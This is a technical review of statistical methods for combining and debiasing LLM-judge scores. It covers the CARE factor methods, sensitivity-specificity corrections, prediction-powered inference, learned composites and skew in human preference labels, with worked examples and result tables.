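Here u₁ is the quality eigenvector, λ₁ is its eigenvalue, and the remaining terms belong to the other factors. An eigenvector and its negative describe the same factor, so whether the rule subtracts or adds u₂ depends on an arbitrary choice of sign, which the rule's description does not specify.

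A demonstration on question-answering data shows that CARE easily separates quality from a bias found mainly in a few judges, in this case two of fourteen. Zhao and colleagues combined ten language-model judges with two human raters and two simple programs, one of which scored answers by their length. The length program had a loading of 0.74 on the second factor but only 0.10 on the quality factor. One small Gemma model had a loading of 0.60 on the second factor, and every other judge's loading was at most 0.29 in absolute value. The human raters' loadings on the quality factor were only 0.34, compared with 0.80 for the highest-loading model, so that factor may partly reflect what the models have in common.

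The proof that CARE can recover the factors assumes that they are independent and differ in strength, and that the judges' loadings on them are orthogonal. Loadings on two factors are orthogonal when the products of each judge's two loadings add up to zero. If every judge rewards both quality and length, all the products are positive and the sum can't be zero. The exact guarantee therefore doesn't cover a length bias that all the judges have in the same direction. A second theorem allows small departures from orthogonality, but the possible error grows as the factors become closer in strength.

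### The tensor version for binary and pairwise data

CARE-Tensor is for right-or-wrong verdicts and pairwise preferences. It assumes that answers fall into four types: good or bad, each with or without one hidden bias feature. It uses S to sort the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between them, then averages the products of three scores, one from each group. These averages form a three-dimensional table, or tensor:

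T = Σ π_qc · μ¹_qc ⊗ μ²_qc ⊗ μ³_qc

The sum runs over the four types. π_qc is the share of answers of each type, the μ terms are the three groups' average scores for it, and ⊗ means every possible product of their entries. Averages over pairs of judges fit many different sets of factors equally well. Averages over triples can pin down one set, provided that the four types produce sufficiently different patterns of scores. (With normally distributed scores, the triple averages carry no extra information, which is why CARE-SVD uses only pairs.)

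The decomposition finds the four types but doesn't identify which contain the good answers. CARE-Tensor scores each type using the leading eigenvector of L and labels the two highest-scoring types good. Suppose quality adds one point and length adds three, so the types average 4 (short and bad), 5 (short and good), 7 (long and bad) and 8 (long and good). If every judge gives these averages, the two long types score highest, and the method outputs the probability that an answer is long.

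In one simulation, Zhao and colleagues made a bias the dominant pattern in the covariances. CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance, while CARE-Tensor stayed accurate. But they gave CARE-Tensor the correct groups of judges and used some labelled examples to identify the good types, so the simulation tested the decomposition but not whether the good types can be identified without labels.

### Results on twelve datasets

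CARE-SVD had the lowest mean absolute error on all six datasets with numerical ratings. The judges were small models, so the results may not apply to stronger ones.

| Dataset | Scale | Majority vote | Plain average | CARE-SVD | Reduction against plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 0–100 | 31.15 | 33.66 | 27.63 | 18% |
| FeedbackQA (answers) | 1–5 | 0.822 | 0.830 | 0.730 | 12% |
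| Review-5K (research papers) | 1–10 | 2.608 | 2.274 | 1.957 | 14% |
| Summarize (summaries) | 0–7 | 1.417 | 1.394 | 1.325 | 5% |
| UltraFeedback (answers) | 0–10 | 0.851 | 0.686 | 0.623 | 9% |
| Yelp (reviews) | 1–5 | 0.923 | 1.037 | 0.694 | 33% |

The 26.8% reduction reported in the abstract compares CARE-SVD with a majority vote on UltraFeedback. A majority vote is a poor way to combine numerical scores, and compared with the plain average, the reduction on UltraFeedback is only 9%. UltraFeedback's reference scores also come partly from GPT-4.

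Zhao and colleagues report average improvements of 17.37% over the plain average and 12.75% over the majority vote. Adding the six errors together before calculating the improvement gives the same figures, but ASSET then outweighs everything else because it uses a hundred-point scale. Averaging the six percentage reductions instead gives 15% over the plain average and 18% over the majority vote.

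Zhao and colleagues used some labels in their tests, choosing γ by its performance on a held-out 15% of the data. Some of the gain may also come from rescaling. Covariances don't determine the human scale's starting point or range, so the quality factor has to be converted into points on that scale, and the paper does not describe how this was done.

On FeedbackQA and Summarize, CARE-SVD found only one sizable factor. It had no second factor to remove, so the improvement on these datasets must come from weighting or scaling the judges better. The judges may have shared no important bias, or the bias may have been part of the first factor.

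The results for binary and pairwise data are more mixed. The table shows accuracy. "Best older method" means the most accurate of the other rules tested, which include Dawid–Skene.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Plain average | Best older method | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 69.0% | 73.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
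| PKU-Better | 70.1% | 72.6% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-Safer | 69.8% | 71.7% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 63.4% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-SVD lost to a majority vote on three of the six datasets, and it did only a little better than guessing on SHP, a set of human preferences between pairs of responses. CARE-Tensor beat both the majority vote and the plain average on all six, with a lead of 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points over the average. The claim that CARE was best on five of the six datasets is based on the better version's result for each dataset. An evaluator without labels couldn't tell which version had done better, and should use CARE-Tensor for this kind of data.

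### Injected style bias and deceptive answers

In the style test described earlier, emojis and decorative formatting moved the plain average by 0.51 points and CARE-SVD's score by 0.38. Fake citations moved them by 0.33 and 0.23. CARE therefore removed only about a quarter of the movement. Even this may overstate the benefit, because any rule that compresses its scores into a narrower range would also make them move less.

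Another test used deceptive answers that contained only punctuation or a stock opening phrase. Although the judges saw the correct answer alongside each one, the majority vote accepted between 44% and 67% of these deceptive answers, depending on the type. CARE-Tensor accepted none of two types and between 37% and 50% of the other four. These figures cover only wrong answers, so a rule that rejected everything would score perfectly. Evaluating a rule also requires the share of correct answers it accepts.

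### A bias that agreement cannot reveal

CARE assumes that the strongest pattern the judges share, the first factor, is quality. Zhao and colleagues checked this on the six rating datasets, where the first factor matched human ratings better than any other factor they recovered. But the first factor can also include a bias, which remains even when CARE chooses the right factor.

Suppose judge j's score is a_j·q + w_j·f plus noise, where q is quality and f is length. To keep the numbers simple, let q, f and the noise be independent, each with a variance of 1. The covariance between two judges is

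Cov(s_j, s_k) = a_j·a_k + w_j·w_k

The table describes three different panels of three judges. Within each panel, every judge has the same ratio of length bias to quality sensitivity.

| Panel | Sensitivity to quality | Sensitivity to length | Correlation of the shared factor with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length bias | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
| Moderate bias | 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 | 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.8 |
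| Strong bias | 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 | 0.6 |

All three panels have the same covariance matrix:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Judge 2 | 1.50 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| Judge 3 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |

For example, the covariance between judges 1 and 2 is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.5 on the moderately biased panel and 1.0 × 1.5 = 1.5 on the unbiased panel. CARE would find one factor in each case and label it as quality. On the strongly biased panel, that factor has a correlation of 0.8 with length and only 0.6 with quality.

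If quality, length and noise are normally distributed, the three panels' scores have the same distribution, so no method that uses only the scores can tell the panels apart, however many answers are scored. Adding judges with the same ratio wouldn't help either. Using CARE-Tensor with binary features doesn't solve the problem, because the four types' average scores would all lie on one line, and its proof requires them to differ in more directions. An offset can't be detected either, because it doesn't change any covariance.

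Quality and a shared bias can be separated when judges differ in how sensitive they are to the bias relative to quality, but the strongest factor can still contain the bias. In an example with four judges, each has a quality sensitivity of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and two also have a length sensitivity of 1. The plain average has a length-to-quality weight ratio of 0.50. If CARE splits the precision matrix perfectly into two factors, weighting the judges by the first factor alone raises this ratio to 0.62, because the biased judges agree with each other more and so get larger weights. Subtracting the second factor changes the ratio to 0.38 or 0.93, depending on the sign chosen for that factor.

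### What a few anchor items add

Telling the panels apart requires information beyond the scores. The padding test described earlier is one source, and it needs no human ratings. If someone lengthens answers by one standard deviation without changing their quality, the first judge's scores rise by 0.6 points on the moderately biased panel and stay the same on the unbiased one.

Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of anchor items, which are answers with trusted human ratings, to choose the factor that agrees best with those ratings. This helps when CARE has found separate factors for quality and length and ranked them wrongly, but not when it has found only one factor.

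In that case, the evaluator has to record the length of each anchor as well as its rating. Suppose the moderately biased panel is large enough for the noise to average out. Its shared factor is then g = 0.8q + 0.6f, which rearranges to

q = 1.25g − 0.75f

A regression of the human ratings on g and length estimates both coefficients. On the unbiased panel, the length coefficient would be zero. If the noise in the human ratings has a standard deviation of 0.5, then 25 anchors give the length coefficient a standard error of about 0.13, small enough to distinguish −0.75 from zero. The anchors need to vary in length, ideally with some good short answers and some bad long ones. The human raters also need to not share the judges' bias. If they add 0.3 points for each standard deviation of length, the estimated coefficient is −0.45 instead of −0.75, and the corrected score keeps the raters' bias.

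## Correct or learn the composite from human labels

Human labels can reveal a bias that every judge shares, which comparing the judges with each other cannot do. An evaluator can use the labels to correct an average, such as the share of a model's answers that are good, or to fit a formula that combines the judges' scores for each answer into a composite. Correcting an average takes fewer labels and fewer assumptions than fitting a formula. Both uses assume that the labels are right.

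### Correct a pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's answers, and let θ be the share that are really good. The judge's sensitivity q₁ is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity q₀ is the share of bad answers that it fails. The pass rate p includes good answers passed correctly and bad answers passed by mistake:

p = q₁·θ + (1 − q₀)·(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

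If the sensitivity is 0.95 and the specificity is 0.60, θ is 0.40/0.55, or 72.7%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) apply it to language-model judges.

This judge's raw pass rate overstates θ when θ is below 88.9% and understates it when θ is above that. Like the agreeable judges described earlier, the judge also shrinks the gaps between models, here to 55% of their true size.

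The formula also works for a panel's majority vote, as long as the evaluator measures the sensitivity and specificity of the vote itself. The judges don't have to err independently, because the vote's measured error rates already include their shared mistakes. But the formula corrects only the average and doesn't show which passed answers are bad.

### When the judge rarely fails an answer

Dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J, magnifies errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. In the example, J is 0.55, so an error of one point in the pass rate becomes an error of 1.8 points in θ. For an agreeable judge that passes 96% of good answers and fails only 25% of bad ones, J is 0.21 and the same error becomes 4.8 points.

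The sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. With n judged answers, and with m₀ bad and m₁ good answers in the human-labelled set, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

Var = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/J²

With 1,000 judged answers, 100 labelled answers of each kind and a true θ of 72.7%, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.4 points for the first judge and 9.9 points for the agreeable one. The first judge's raw pass rate has a standard error of 1.3 points, but it is 7.3 points too high.

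Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used 10% of the votes to measure the judge's errors and the rest to check the result. For six models, the 95% confidence intervals contained the human win rate in 95–99% of random splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models with similar win rates.

A small labelled set can also make a judge look perfect. If the judge passes all 20 good answers in the set, the estimated sensitivity is 1 and the formula treats that value as certain. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one success and one failure to each count. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses a Bayesian calculation for the same purpose.

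The frequency of a rare outcome is hard to estimate even with an accurate judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. It correctly identified 61 of the 70 pairs labelled similar and 91 of the 94 labelled dissimilar, so J is 0.84. If it then called a hypothetical 5% of a large set similar, the corrected share would be 2.2%, with a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. The standard error is this large because the false-positive rate is estimated from only three mistakes in 94 pairs.

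*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a worse case, a judge in a commercial system that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge flags nothing, its output alone doesn't limit how high the true failure rate could be. The one-in-five figure can't be used directly in the correction formula, because it is a share of failure patterns and the formula needs the share of faulty conversation turns that the judge flags.

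### Add the average difference between people and the judge

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, works on any numerical scale. The judge scores N answers, and people label a separate random sample of n answers from the same source, which the judge scores too. Write f for a judge's score and y for a human label. The estimate is

mean of f over the N answers + mean of (y − f) over the n labelled answers

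The two f terms cancel on average, leaving the mean human label no matter how biased the judge is. A panel's composite can also serve as f.

The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

standard error = √(σ_f²/N + σ_d²/n)

Here σ_f is the standard deviation of the judge's scores and σ_d that of the differences y − f. (If the labelled answers are part of the larger set, the formula is still a good approximation when N is much larger than n.)

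Suppose a judge gives 10,000 answers an average score of 7.4 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2. On 200 labelled answers, people score 0.9 points lower than the judge on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts the 0.9 from the judge's average, which gives an estimate of 6.5 with a standard error of 0.11. If the human labels have a standard deviation of 2.2, the average of those 200 labels alone has a standard error of 0.16, and people would have to label about 415 answers to match PPI's precision without the judge.

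PPI can do worse than the labels alone when the judge is poor, because then y − f varies more than y. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ:

estimate = ȳ + λ·(f̄_N − f̄_n)

Here ȳ is the mean human label, and f̄_N and f̄_n are the judge's means on the large set and the labelled set. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. When N is very large, the best λ is Cov(y, f)/σ_f². The estimate's variance is then 1 − ρ² times the variance of ȳ, where ρ is the correlation between judge and label.

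The table compares the methods when people label 200 random answers, the judge scores an unlimited number, and 72.7% of answers are good. The entries are standard errors in percentage points, calculated from the formulas above.

| Sensitivity / specificity | Labels alone | Sensitivity–specificity correction | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.95 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 / 0.60 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
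| 0.96 / 0.25 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

With the agreeable judge, the sensitivity–specificity correction is three times as noisy as using the human labels alone, and even PPI++ gains almost nothing over them. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for the correction to beat the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85.4%, and θ must also be close enough to one half. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

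PPI also depends on how the evaluator picks the labelled answers. If people label only the answers on which the judges disagree, the average difference won't represent the rest. Most versions of PPI assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) drops that assumption for rankings, where collecting more votes on the pairs of models that are hardest to separate is efficient.

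### Reuse labels from an older model

The one advantage of the sensitivity–specificity correction is that it can reuse old labels. Suppose people labelled the answers of an older model, 90% of which were good. The judge, with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.60, passed 89.5% of them, so the human labels averaged only 0.5 points higher. A new model gives good answers half the time, and the judge passes 67.5% of its answers. PPI with the old labels adds the 0.5 points and gives 68.0%. The sensitivity–specificity correction gives (0.675 + 0.60 − 1)/0.55, which is the correct 50%.

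Lee and colleagues found the same in simulations where they varied the share of good answers in the labelled set. The sensitivity–specificity correction remained unbiased, but PPI became biased. The simulated judge had the same error rates on both sets, though, which may not be true of a real judge. Suppose a judge rejects only 40% of the bad answers from its own model family, instead of the usual 60%. If one of those models has an 80% pass rate, its θ is 57.1%, but a correction that uses the usual specificity of 0.60 would give 72.7%.

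The evaluator should label a random sample from each model where possible and use PPI++. Reusing old labels takes less work, but I would want at least a few dozen new labels on bad answers before relying on them, because a change in specificity causes most of the error.

### Fourteen agreeable judges

Jain and colleagues tried several ways of correcting agreeable judges. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect student programs and then judged one another's feedback. People had annotated the feedback from six of these models, and between 86.5% and 95.4% of it was valid, depending on the model. The table gives the errors in the estimated share of valid feedback, in percentage points.

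| Method | Error | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 | largest error over six models |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 | largest error over six models |
| Majority vote, repaired data | 4.8 | largest error over six models |
| Four "invalid" votes suffice, repaired data | 2.8 | largest error over six models |
| Regression calibrated on five annotated sets | 1.2 | average error for the one model left out |

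Missing data is the likely cause of the majority vote's 14.8-point error. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable, and the majority rule called an item invalid unless eight of the fourteen judges approved it. Repairing the labels and matching them to the right feedback cut the missing share to 3.5% and the error to 4.8 points. Agreeableness can't explain the original error because it would inflate the scores. The weakest model's feedback was 86.5% valid, so no method could overestimate any model by more than 13.5 points, and the majority vote must have underestimated one.

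The fair comparison for the four-vote minority veto is therefore 4.8 against 2.8. Both figures look better than they are, because the six models were so similar that guessing 91% for all of them would give a largest error of 4.5 points.

### How far the threshold of four transfers

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four and measured its error on the same human annotations, so the 2.8-point error is probably an underestimate. The veto also missed most of the bad feedback. It rejected only 30.9% of invalid items, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and passed 95.5% of valid ones.

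Its estimates were accurate mainly because two kinds of mistake cancelled. If a share g of a model's feedback is valid, the veto passes

0.955·g + 0.691·(1 − g)

This equals g when g is 93.9%, which is close to the true share for five of the six models. For a model whose feedback was only 70% valid, the veto would report about 88%. (For the weakest annotated model, the formula predicts an error of 5.4 points, above the reported maximum of 2.8, so the veto's error rates probably differ between models.)

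The best threshold also depends on how many judges there are and how often they err together. If fourteen judges erred independently, and each accepted 96% of valid items and rejected 25% of invalid ones, four or more would reject 48% of invalid items and 0.2% of valid ones. All fourteen would miss only 1.8% of invalid items. In the real data, all fourteen missed 26% of invalid items, which no threshold can catch.

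A panel of five therefore can't reuse the threshold of four votes, which would be a large majority, or the proportion 4/14, which comes to 1.4 votes. The evaluator has to try each threshold on one set of labelled items and test the chosen one on another. The veto is most useful for deciding which answers a person should check. It still needs one of the corrections above when it is used to estimate a model's average quality.

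### Calibrate all the judges at once

The regression applies the pass-rate equation to every judge and model together. If model i's share of valid feedback is g_i, and judge j has sensitivity v_j⁺ and specificity v_j⁻, the expected share that the judge approves is

P_ij = g_i·v_j⁺ + (1 − g_i)·(1 − v_j⁻)

Fourteen models and fourteen judges give 196 observed approval rates, but these alone don't determine the 42 unknowns. If the g_i all move up or spread out, the judges' error rates can change to produce the same P_ij. Without human annotations, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points.

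Jain and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the human annotations, with the heaviest weight on specificity. With only one annotated model, the regression matched the best voting rule, and more annotated models reduced the error further. The regression also worked well when verdicts were missing.

The 1.2-point error is an average over six tests, each of which left out one annotated model and calibrated on the other five. It isn't directly comparable to the veto's 2.8, which is the largest of six errors. A better baseline ignores the judges and predicts the missing model's share from the average of the other five, which gives an average error of 2.3 points (1.8 with the median). Using the judges therefore reduced the error by at most about half.

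Labelling the new model's outputs directly may take less time. The 200 person-hours mentioned earlier covered about 5,060 items from five models, or 2.4 minutes per item. A random sample of about 290 items from a new model would give an average error of roughly 1.2 points and take about 11 hours. On those figures, calibrating on five annotated sets saves time only after about 17 new models, and only if the judges' error rates stay the same across them. The study covers a single task, so error rates and annotation times may be quite different on other tasks.

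### Use the judges' consensus in place of labels

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, correct own-model preference without human labels by using the judges' consensus as the target. Ten models answered the same prompts and judged one another's answers in pairs. Each judge's verdicts produced an Elo rating for every model, a score that rises after a win and falls after a loss:

new rating = old rating + K·(result − expected result)

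In ordinary Elo, the constant K is normally 32, and the result of a comparison is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. UDA trains a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and to replace the result with a value between 0 and 1. The network's inputs include how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the prompt, so it can learn to give less weight to a judge's vote for an answer similar to its own. The training target is the average of the ten judges' ordinary Elo ratings.

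Before the correction, judges rated their own models between 21% below and 56% above the other judges' average. Afterwards the range was 15% below to 4% above. On 100 new prompts with human labels, the average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ranking rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Both correlations are rough because the ranking has only ten models.

The method assumes that the judges' biases differ and partly cancel. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges prefer long answers, the consensus has that preference too and UDA may reinforce it. Their theorem has the same limit. It models the correction as moving each judge's bias ε_k towards the panel's average bias ε̄:

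new ε_k = α·ε_k + (1 − α)·ε̄

The total of the absolute biases can't rise under this rule. But the average of the new biases is still ε̄, so a composite that averages the whole panel doesn't change. The real network is more flexible than this model, but it probably mainly helps someone who uses a single judge, and averaging several judges is a simpler way to get much of the same benefit.

### Learn the composite

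A learned composite uses human labels to decide how much each judge's score should count. The ten judges of Sprejer and colleagues each scored one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity, and the team fitted two kinds of model to their scores. One was a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a smooth curve for each judge:

composite = β + h₁(s₁) + h₂(s₂) + … + h₁₀(s₁₀)

Each curve can stretch, compress or bend one judge's scale, and an evaluator can plot it to see how. The other model was a small neural network with one hidden layer, in which the effect of one judge's score can also depend on another's.

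They used 2,000 answers from UltraFeedback, 80% for fitting and 20% for testing. The labels came from the 14 simulated personas described earlier, not from people.

| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Mean of ten judges, rescaled to 0–10 | 0.498 |
| Linear regression baseline | 0.544 |
| GAM | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

The linear baseline, which only fits a straight line to an existing score, accounted for more than half of the gain over the mean. The difference between the GAM and the neural network is far too small to establish with 400 test answers. With few labels, a fitted line is safer because it has two coefficients, while the GAM has 5 to 10 for each judge.

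The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. In an earlier post about the project, team member Faustino reported an R² of 0.56 for the GAM and 0.24 for the mean. In the later version, the mean's R² was twice as high, while the learned models scored about the same.

The labels limited the R² because each answer's label came from one randomly chosen persona, and the composite had no information about which. When Sprejer and colleagues used the average of all 14 personas as the label, the GAM reached an R² of 0.695. When a single persona labeled every answer, the R² ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student.

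The harmlessness judge's score had little effect on the fitted GAM's predictions, perhaps because few of the answers were harmful. If so, the data could not show how much harmlessness matters, and a composite fitted to ordinary preferences could give a high score to a well-written but dangerous answer. An evaluator who cares about safety should therefore set a separate minimum score for harmlessness.

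### What the judge-distortion test can establish

Sprejer and colleagues also distorted the judges' scores in five ways, which included making the judges too harsh or too generous, pushing their scores towards the middle, and shifting all the scores up or down. The mean lost up to 40% of its R², while the learned models stayed fairly stable, and the GAM was the most stable.

They don't specify whether they refitted the models to the distorted scores, and the result means different things depending on whether they did. If a composite multiplies the mean of ten judges by 2.5 to convert a 0–4 scale to 0–10, and every judge starts scoring 0.4 points higher, the composite rises by one point. Refitting it on labelled answers would subtract that point. A model that keeps its old coefficients cannot distinguish more generous judges from better answers.

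The published explanation is that learned models estimate each judge's calibration during training, which suggests that the models were refit after the judges changed. The stability of the linear regression also suggests this, since a linear model with fixed coefficients can't remove a shift. Neither is proof, because a fixed model whose weights add up to less than 2.5 would also move less than the mean. Until this is settled, the test supports refitting a composite after its judges change, but it doesn't show that a composite can handle a change nobody has noticed.

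Faustino notes that any change to the set of judges requires retraining the composite. This doesn't require new human labels, because the evaluator can run the changed judges on the answers that people have already labelled.

The distortions were also easy to undo because they kept each judge's ordering of the answers. A curve can map a harsh judge's 5 back to a 7 if every 5 from that judge means the same thing. But a judge with length bias might give a 7 to both a good short answer and a mediocre long one, and no curve fitted to that judge's score can separate them. As with the anchor items, the composite would need length as an extra input (or other judges without the bias) and labels from people who don't share the bias.

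## Check whether the human labels are themselves skewed

Every correction in the previous section moves the composite towards the human labels. If the labels are 0.5 points too high, a composite fitted to them will be too. Prediction-powered inference doesn't avoid this, because it estimates the average label. Collecting more labels only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

Held-out labels from the same raters have the same skew. If those labels are 0.5 points too high on average, a composite with the same skew has an average signed error of zero against them, while an accurate composite appears to be 0.5 points too low. If the labels have a variance of 4, this offset also lowers the accurate composite's R² by 0.25/4, or about 0.06. An evaluator who trusts the validation set would therefore choose the skewed composite.

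A skew that depends on content also changes how the fit weights the judges. Suppose one judge scores quality exactly, a second adds one point to long answers, and the raters add half a point to long answers. The average of the two judges' scores then matches the labels perfectly, so the fit gives the biased judge half the weight.

### What people reward besides quality

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) measured the preferences for long answers and for formatted answers in MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 annotators cast 30,847 votes on 10,461 pairs of answers. An answer counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one, and as formatted if it contained Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) made similar counts in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection of preference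 data for training reward models.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which a language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier evidence, including a test of whether a language model could reproduce human votes by following the rule "prefer the longer answer".

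| Feature | Data | How often people chose the answer with it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times as many words | MultiPref | 73% |
| Markdown | MultiPref | 73% |
| List structure | Skywork | 65.5% |
| Jargon | Skywork | 54.4% |
| Greater length | Chatbot Arena | 57.1% |
| Greater length | PRISM | 57.7% |
| Exaggerated agreement with the user | Rewritten pairs | about 50% |

(The MultiPref percentages come from the published log-odds of 0.99 and 0.98. They probably overlap, since formatted answers tend to be longer.)

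Only the last row holds the rest of the answer roughly constant. In the other rows, people may have chosen the longer answer because it was better. The same problem affects *JudgmentBench* (2026), where about 66% of the annotators' preference for the better outputs is associated with length, but those outputs were also longer by construction. When Ferrara and colleagues estimated the length preference together with answer quality, their estimate of the length preference fell from 0.99 to between 0.69 and 0.81, which corresponds to choosing the longer of two equally good answers 67–69% of the time.

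In the controlled test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions on average across the five features, with a correlation of −0.12. The exception was lists, which people chose about as often as reward models did. These raters had to write a detailed justification for each choice, which may have made them more careful than most annotators. By contrast, *compar:IA* (2026), the French government's public site for comparing models, warns that some users may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers.

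The evidence on whether raters prefer responses that agree with them is mixed too. People showed no preference for flattery in the controlled test, but *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2024 finding that matching the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of human preference. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) had people review labels in Anthropic-HH, an older preference dataset. They judged 33 of 100 randomly drawn labels wrong in its test for sycophancy, and 13 of 100 in its test for length bias.

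The evidence on tone is weaker. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists expressed confidence and sycophancy as features likely to be entangled with length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that chosen answers are slightly more positive in tone than rejected ones and describes the length effect in its data as consistent but modest.

An evaluator can reasonably suspect a length or formatting skew in any set of human preferences, but the size of the skew varies too much between datasets to reuse a correction from another dataset.

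### Corrupt the labels on purpose

Sprejer and colleagues refitted their learned composite as they replaced a growing share of the simulated raters with the three biased kinds described earlier. With no biased raters, its R² was about 0.575.

| Corruption | What the biased raters did | Reported R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | varied each rating by about 3 points | above 0.50 with 30% of raters corrupted |
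| Shift | rated up to 2 points too high or too low | below 0.40 with 50% corrupted |
| Compression | squeezed 0–10 into 2–8 | below 0.40 with 50% corrupted, the worst of the three |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the composite tolerates noise but not systematic distortion, and that it works reasonably well up to a contamination rate of about 20%. Noise does the least damage, which makes sense because random errors leave the average label for each kind of answer unchanged. The result for compression is harder to explain.

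### Recalculate the fall in R²

Let m be the prediction of a composite fitted to clean labels. If half of the labels y become 2 + 0.6y, a least-squares fit aims halfway between the two versions:

0.5·m + 0.5·(2 + 0.6m) = 0.8m + 1

The new prediction differs from m by only 0.2 points for each point that m lies from 5. Tested on clean labels, R² therefore falls by

0.04·[0.575 + (ȳ − 5)²/V]

where ȳ is the mean label and V is the variance of the labels. In an earlier version of the experiment with eight personas, Faustino reported a mean squared error of 3.06 and an R² of 0.57, which implies a V of 3.06/0.43, or about 7.1.

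If half the labels instead rise by 2 points, the fit approximates m + 1, and R² falls by 1/V, or 0.14. The table gives the expected R² when half the training labels are corrupt.

| Corruption of half the labels | Clean test labels | Test labels corrupted in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Compression, mean label 5 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Compression, mean label 7 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| All 2 points too high | 0.43 | 0.50 |
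| Half of these 2 points too high, half 2 too low | 0.57 | 0.45 |

Compression should lower R² only a little, and a shift in one direction should lower it more. The paper reports that compression lowers R² more than the shift does, and by much more than the calculation allows. Even if the mean label were 9.2, about the highest possible on this scale with a variance of 7.1, compression would leave an R² of 0.45 on clean test labels.

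Three details of the experiment could matter, and Sprejer and colleagues don't specify any of them.

- Whether they corrupted the test labels. Doing so barely changes the result for compression. It would also have lowered the R² under 30% noise to about 0.42 if the noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, which contradicts the reported value above 0.50. (If 3 points was the most that any rating could move, the figure would be 0.51, which doesn't contradict it.)
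- Whether they clipped shifted ratings to the range 0–10. Clipping would make an upward shift milder, because a 9 could rise by only one point.
- How many biased raters were generous and how many were harsh. On clean test labels, an even mix would make the shift nearly harmless. Compression would then be worse than the shift, as reported, but neither would bring R² below 0.40.

Chance is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because the standard error of R² with 400 test answers is only about 0.03. The paper gives no error bars, and the cause remains unknown. Until someone reruns the experiment, an evaluator shouldn't rely on the 20% tolerance or the ranking of the three distortions.

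### The measure decides which corruption looks worst

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), by contrast, found that systematic shifts in the labels lowered accuracy less than random labels did. It trained reward models on graded preferences and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a model scores the better of two answers higher. Accuracy was 84.3% with uncorrupted labels, between 80.8% and 84.6% with shifted labels, and 75.7% when half of the labels were random. This accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so an offset in the labels need not change it.

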